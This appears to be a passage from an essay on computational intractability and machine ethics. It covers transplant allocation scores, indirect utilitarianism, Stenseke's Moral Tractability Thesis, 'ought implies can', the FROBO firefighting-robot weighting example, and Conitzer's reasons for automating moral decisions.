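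Better measurement may help as much as better search. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes a study by Grace Lyden and colleagues of a score based on five laboratory values and four treatment devices. Given one patient who soon dies without a transplant and one who doesn't, the score ranks the first as being at greater risk about 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the current system's six levels. Of the patients the score would rank first for a donor heart, 15.7% died within six weeks without a transplant, compared with 11.2% under the current system. The comparison doesn't show how long these patients would live after a transplant, which was part of the outcome that participants in the other study valued most.

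### How these problems differ from open-ended decisions

Kidney exchange is good evidence that an NP-hard problem can be manageable at the size of a national programme, but other such problems may be less manageable. Kidney programmes keep cycles short, and two cycles conflict only when they share a patient-donor pair, so a solver can list every interaction in advance. A flood agency, by contrast, may not know that a shelter depends on a particular road until the road fails.

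The objective is also unusually clear. Most people accept that more transplants are better, so Freedman and colleagues could use the contested priorities only to break ties. In lung allocation, contested priorities determine the ranking, and a shift of five points out of 100 provoked a national dispute. An agency that weighs health against income and freedom would have to settle many more questions of priority, often without a shared measure of success.

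Transplant programmes also consider only the people on their lists. Sinha points out that the lung score can't influence whether a doctor refers a patient, or how sick the patient is by then. A patient no doctor refers gets no score, and so would never get an organ even from a perfect search of the list.

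## Arguments about what intractability means for ethics

Critics called utilitarian calculation impossible in practice long before anyone proved that parts of it were NP-hard. Their usual target is act utilitarianism, on which the right act is the available one that produces the most welfare. Nobody can list every available act, trace its consequences and add up everyone's welfare before having to choose. Some critics conclude that the theory is useless, and others conclude that it is false. The hardness theorems strengthen the objection because they suggest that faster thinking wouldn't always help.

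### A standard of rightness or a procedure for deciding

Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argues that such objections confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for deciding what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents consequentialism as an account of what makes acts right, according to which an act's rightness depends only on the consequences of the act or of something related to it, such as a general rule. Similarly, the shortest delivery route is the one with the fewest kilometres, even if finding it is NP-hard, and a driver who settles for a decent route has no reason to doubt that definition.

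Peter Railton and R. M. Hare developed the distinction into accounts of how a utilitarian should live. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls these accounts indirect utilitarianism. On Railton's view, a man may visit his sick wife out of love, without calculating, as long as he would change his habits if he came to believe they did more harm than good. Hare describes two levels of moral thinking. People follow simple learned rules at the intuitive level, and calculate at the critical level to choose those rules and settle conflicts between them. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, likewise explains why consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules.

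### Whether the distinction helps a machine's designers

A person can accept a standard of rightness without settling on a decision procedure, but a program has to follow one. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) say in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that the main challenge in designing morally acceptable machines is developing adequate decision procedures, more than identifying criteria of rightness. Bales's reply may therefore answer the objection to utilitarianism without giving designers the procedure they need. Stenseke (2022) also warns that the choice of theory and algorithm can greatly affect how long a decision takes, which matters when a car is avoiding a collision or a robot is operating on a patient.

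Designers can still use the standard to compare procedures without knowing the best plan. If one procedure finds a plan worth 700 units of welfare in a simulated flood and another finds a plan worth 760, the second has 60 units less regret, whatever the best plan is worth. Designers can repeat the comparison over thousands of simulated floods and install the procedure with the higher average welfare. However, the test is only as good as the simulation, and in a real flood the agency sees only the results of the plan it carried out.

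Hare's two levels of moral thinking can be split between the designers, who think critically in advance, and the machine, which follows their rules. The weak point is the switch between levels. Stenseke notes that a fast rule can miss a better outcome that further reflection would have found, and calls trusting rules because they have worked so far "optimistic conservatism". A machine therefore needs a quick test for cases that its rules don't fit, and any such test will miss some of them.

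### Are perfect moral machines impossible?

Stenseke firmly concludes from his survey of hardness results that perfect moral machines are impossible. He relies on results about planning, causal inference, changing environments, strategic behaviour, logic and learning, where some problems are intractable and others are undecidable.

The conclusion follows if a perfect machine is one that quickly finds the best action in every possible case. For the NP-hard problems, it also depends on P and NP being different, but for the undecidable ones it doesn't. An agency may not need to handle every possible case, however. If it never has more than 25 projects, it can check every combination in well under a second, so it will always find the best plan if its forecasts are correct.

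Bounded optimality compares a machine's program only with other programs that the machine could run. By this standard, a perfect machine is possible, though perhaps nobody could identify it. Stenseke similarly advises developers to aim for the best possible result with limited resources.

The impossibility claim is also no reason to prefer human decision makers, who don't solve every case either. Stenseke adds that complexity results may matter little for many real systems. For example, the most discussed ethical problems with social robots concern deception, dignity and trust.

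### The Moral Tractability Thesis

Some cognitive scientists hold that a model of a human mental ability must be tractable, because people exercise that ability. Stenseke extends this idea to ethics. In his Moral Tractability Thesis, he claims that computational tractability constrains moral behaviour, problem-solving and thought. He uses a generous notion of tractability, which allows running time to grow exponentially in one part of the input if that part stays small. With a million people and 15 interacting projects, scoring every combination for everyone would take a system about 33 billion steps, or roughly half a minute. This counts as tractable because only the number of projects appears in the exponent.

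Stenseke proposes four uses for the thesis. It could guide experiments on how people make moral decisions. It could help decide whether someone who acted wrongly had bad values or merely lacked time, memory or knowledge. It could serve as a standard for moral theories, which should pose problems that their followers can solve. It could also help identify the theory that yields the most moral value for an agent with given resources.

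The third use is the most contentious. Stenseke applies it to a theory only to the extent that the theory aims to guide action, and Bales could accept that while denying that a standard of rightness has this aim. It would go too far to call every theory that requires intractable computation defective, because the choice between theories would then depend on irrelevant features of the problem. When an agency divides indivisible items with additive values, this test would count against Nash and egalitarian welfare, which are NP-hard to maximise, and in favour of the sum. But the sum is easy to maximise only because it ignores inequality, and that ease is no evidence that inequality doesn't matter.

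Stenseke also hopes that the thesis will exclude "self-effacing" theories as guides to action. A theory is self-effacing if people do better by its own standard when they follow a different theory. He gives act utilitarianism as the typical example. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a theory can be self-effacing without being false. Similarly, sleep can be worth having even though someone who wants to fall asleep may do better by not trying to.

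The fourth use even depends on the distinction that the strong claim would abolish. Stenseke needs a measure of moral value that applies to all tractable theories to say which of them yields the most, and that measure may itself be intractable to maximise. He recognises the difficulty when he asks what standards should guide the revision of a moral theory to make it feasible.

The thesis is more convincing about blame. The difficulty of the search is a fair excuse for an agency that misses the best of a billion billion combinations, but not if the agency never ran a simple greedy method that would have found a much better plan in a second.

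### What "ought implies can" requires

Many philosophers accept that people are obliged to do only what they can do. If nobody can find the best plan in time, this principle seems to imply that nobody is obliged to choose it. The argument depends on what "can" means. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2020) distinguishes ten versions of the principle and formalises them in a logic of what agents bring about through their choices.

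In one sense, an agent can do something if one of the choices now available to it would guarantee the result. Philosophers also use "ability" in a more demanding sense, which requires know-how or technical skill. If a safe has a million possible codes, someone who doesn't know the code can open it in the first sense, because they can dial the right numbers, but not in the second.

Officials could sign the order that funds the best relief plan, so in one sense they can choose it, and the obligation to choose it remains. In another sense they can't, because they don't know which order to sign. An NP-hardness theorem doesn't affect the first kind of ability, because it concerns finding the best plan, not adopting it.

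Defenders of the demanding sense have a good argument about blame, since it seems unfair to punish officials for failing to guess a code. Defenders of the weaker sense can point out that when someone later discovers the better plan, the officials may say "we should have done that", and mean it, without thinking they were at fault.

If know-how is required, the utilitarian needs a more modest duty, such as choosing the best plan the agent can find in time. This duty grows with the agent's resources, so an agency with a faster computer would have stricter obligations. This duty also faces the same objection, because finding the best search method can be harder than solving the original problem. The regress has to stop somewhere, for instance at a duty to use the best of the methods the designers have compared.

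Van Berkel and Lyon discuss another version, which requires only that an agent ought to be able to do what is obligatory. Under this version, an agency that can't evaluate its plans within a day would not be excused. It would have a further duty to become able to do so, by collecting data and testing its software before the flood season. However, no amount of preparation is known to be enough for the worst cases of an NP-hard problem.

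### Giving a theory less weight when resources are short

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, propose a different response to limited resources. They imagine FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can deal with only one of two rooms. One contains scarce insulin for dozens of diabetics, and the other contains an unconscious patient. FROBO predicts that the blockade will last and calculates that saving the insulin will save more lives. A more thorough analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end soon.

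FROBO combines a utilitarian theory with a deontological one, whose single rule is to fight the fire where someone is in immediate danger. Each theory has a credence, which represents the share of the population that supports it. To score an action, FROBO multiplies each theory's score by its credence and adds the results. Szabo and Modgil argue that the credences should change with the context, and separately for each action. In their example, the utilitarian theory starts with a credence of 0.6 and the rule with 0.4. Because the forecast about insulin is unreliable, they cap the utilitarian credence for the left room at 0.1. They then rescale the credences to add up to 1, which gives utilitarianism 0.2 and the rule 0.8.

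The left room scores 1 under the utilitarian theory and 0 under the rule, while the right room scores 0 and 3. The left room's total is 0.2 and the right room's is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so FROBO saves the patient. It would also have done so with the original credences, which give the left room a total of only 0.6. The adjustment would change the choice if the right room scored 1 instead of 3 under the rule. The totals for the left and right rooms would then be 0.6 and 0.4 before the adjustment, and 0.2 and 0.4 after it.

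Szabo and Modgil prove that this approach can select an action that every theory ranks lower. In their second example, both theories prefer the left room. One is act utilitarianism, and the other is a two-level theory that calculates only when it has no suitable rule. Limited resources make both theories' scores for the left room unreliable, so the weights there don't change. For the right room, the two-level theory relies on a rule about saving lives and gains weight:

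| Theory | Left room: weight | Left room: score | Right room: weight | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level theory | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

FROBO goes to the right room. Szabo and Modgil think this is acceptable and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their illustration, each department at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted them at a lower rate because more women applied to selective departments. The comparison seems to count against their view, because the department figures are the better guide to how Berkeley treated applicants, and the corresponding figures here favour the left room.

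The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point. Subtracting 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores leaves its preference for the left room just as strong, but changes the totals to 1 for the left room and 0 for the right. If the weights were the same for both actions, such a shift could never change the decision.

A utilitarian can deal with unreliable forecasts without giving the theory less weight. If the insulin would save 30 people only if the blockade continues, keeping it for them has a higher expected benefit than giving it to the patient only when the probability that the blockade continues is above one in 30. If a robot can't estimate this probability, the problem is its forecast. In the story, a better forecast could have led the utilitarian theory to favour the patient too, so the mistake was in the calculation, not the theory.

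The adjustment also creates a political problem, because the credences represent people's support. In one version of the calculation, a theory endorsed by 60% of the population gets 13% of the influence on a decision, and a developer could reduce that share further by installing a slower processor.

### Hard cases for rules

Szabo and Modgil assume that a machine can apply rules efficiently, but acknowledge that this is disputed. FROBO's rule is easy to apply when only one room contains someone in danger. If both do, the rule doesn't determine which room to choose, and if smoke hides the patient, the robot may not know that the rule applies. Szabo and Modgil also suggest giving rules less weight in novel situations, such as when an ambulance needs to enter a park that is closed to vehicles. Many emergencies are novel and also leave little time, so their adjustment for time pressure would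 give rules more weight while their adjustment for novelty would give them less.

Finding a plan that satisfies many rules can be as hard as finding the one that produces the most welfare. Suppose the agency has 60 yes-or-no decisions to make, and its rules have the form "close the bridge, or open the school, or do not evacuate at night". Deciding whether any plan obeys all the rules is the same NP-complete logic puzzle that makes exact forecasting hard. *On the computational complexity of action evaluations* finds that evaluating actions by machine falls into equivalent complexity classes under consequentialism and deontology.

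Logics of obligation and permission have similar limits. Stenseke's survey reports that in one logic of obligation and choice, it is undecidable whether a statement could be true, and that reasoning in another, which treats norms as conditional rules, is NP-hard or co-NP-hard. Concern for the worst-off doesn't avoid the problem either. When people each pursue their own aims, finding the equilibrium that is best for the worst-off is hard even with two people.

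Rules can still save much computation when somebody has already worked them out. A consequentialist can use them for that reason, as Hooker recommends. If ethical theories are partly strategies for limited agents, as Kanwal and colleagues suggest, choosing between them need not mean choosing between rival standards. If slow robots save more lives by always going to the person in immediate danger, act utilitarianism itself gives a reason to build FROBO that way. Also lowering one's credence in the theory would count the same limitation twice.

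### Approximation and the choice of whom to neglect

A theory may justify using an approximation without settling which one. Suppose a flood agency compares three plans, with welfare measured against doing nothing:

| Plan | Most residents, first month | Farmers, later | People on home oxygen, first month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood the farmland | 1,000 | −900 | 0 | 100 |
| Cut power to a district | 800 | 0 | −600 | 200 |
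| Cut power and lend generators | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |

The full calculation selects the third plan. A system that looks only one month ahead floods the farmland, which harms the farmers. One that uses a random sample containing nobody on home oxygen assigns no benefit to the generators and cuts the power without providing them. A system that merges all the homes in the district into a single group also cuts the power, because it can't evaluate a plan that treats some homes differently. All three systems use the correct welfare function and run without error, but by choosing these approximations, their designers have decided who will bear the loss.

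Baum and Slavkovik argue that choosing how to aggregate people's judgments is a normative decision rather than a neutral technical step. The example supports the same conclusion about choosing an approximation. A designer who limits the forecast to a month because the computer is slow has also decided to ignore later harms, and should be able to defend that decision to the farmers.

Responsibility depends partly on what the designer could have known. Nobody can check every possible subgroup of a million people, and some harms will be impossible to foresee. But if the power company keeps a list of homes with medical equipment, consulting it takes minutes, so an agency that ignored the list couldn't blame computational complexity for the result.

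### Which decisions to leave to people

One reason to leave moral decisions to people is that no mathematical framework for moral reasoning has broad acceptance. Conitzer (2024), in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, grants this but gives seven reasons why people may automate some of them anyway. He doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the risks in any particular case:

| Reason | Conitzer's example | Effect on risk |
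|---|---|---|
| Speed | A car reacting to a crash ahead | No time for review, so no inherent limit on the harm |
| Scale | Sensitive advertisements shown to millions | Reviewing a sample of decisions can limit the harm |
| Complex optimisation | Kidney exchange | People can compare the machine's answer with their own |
| Better models of the world | Designing new drugs | Higher if people can't understand the machine's reasons |
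| Transparent process | Allocating scarce medical resources | Allowing people to overrule the machine weakens the benefit |
| Poor human judgment | Blocking an unwise late-night email | Depends on whether another person has time to check |
| Cost | A public health hotline | Reviewing a sample of decisions can limit the harm |

Conitzer argues that a compromise in which the machine produces a shortlist and people choose from it doesn't work well for kidney exchange. The number of feasible solutions is generally exponential, so the machine has to leave most of them out, and it can't ensure that the shortlist includes a good one without some moral reasoning of its own. The flood example has the same problem. If the system has merged all the homes in the district, officials will see only the plans to flood the farmland or cut the power, so they can't choose the generators.

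Human decision makers approximate too. They overlook groups, discount the distant future and generalise from the few cases they know, usually without keeping a record. People can at least inspect a program's time horizon and how it groups those affected. Conitzer points out that auditors can test an AI system on many inputs and that nobody can bribe it. He suggests allowing people to overrule it only by a supermajority, so that they can stop a serious mistake without reopening every decision to bias or corruption.

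Of these reasons, speed leaves the least room for review, but it applies only to decisions made during the emergency. Officials can spend months beforehand debating the choice of horizon, groups and sampling method with the people affected. A system may still have to simplify further as a deadline approaches, but officials can decide in advance what it should give up first. For example, they might require it to consider fewer projects before it drops any household on the medical equipment list.
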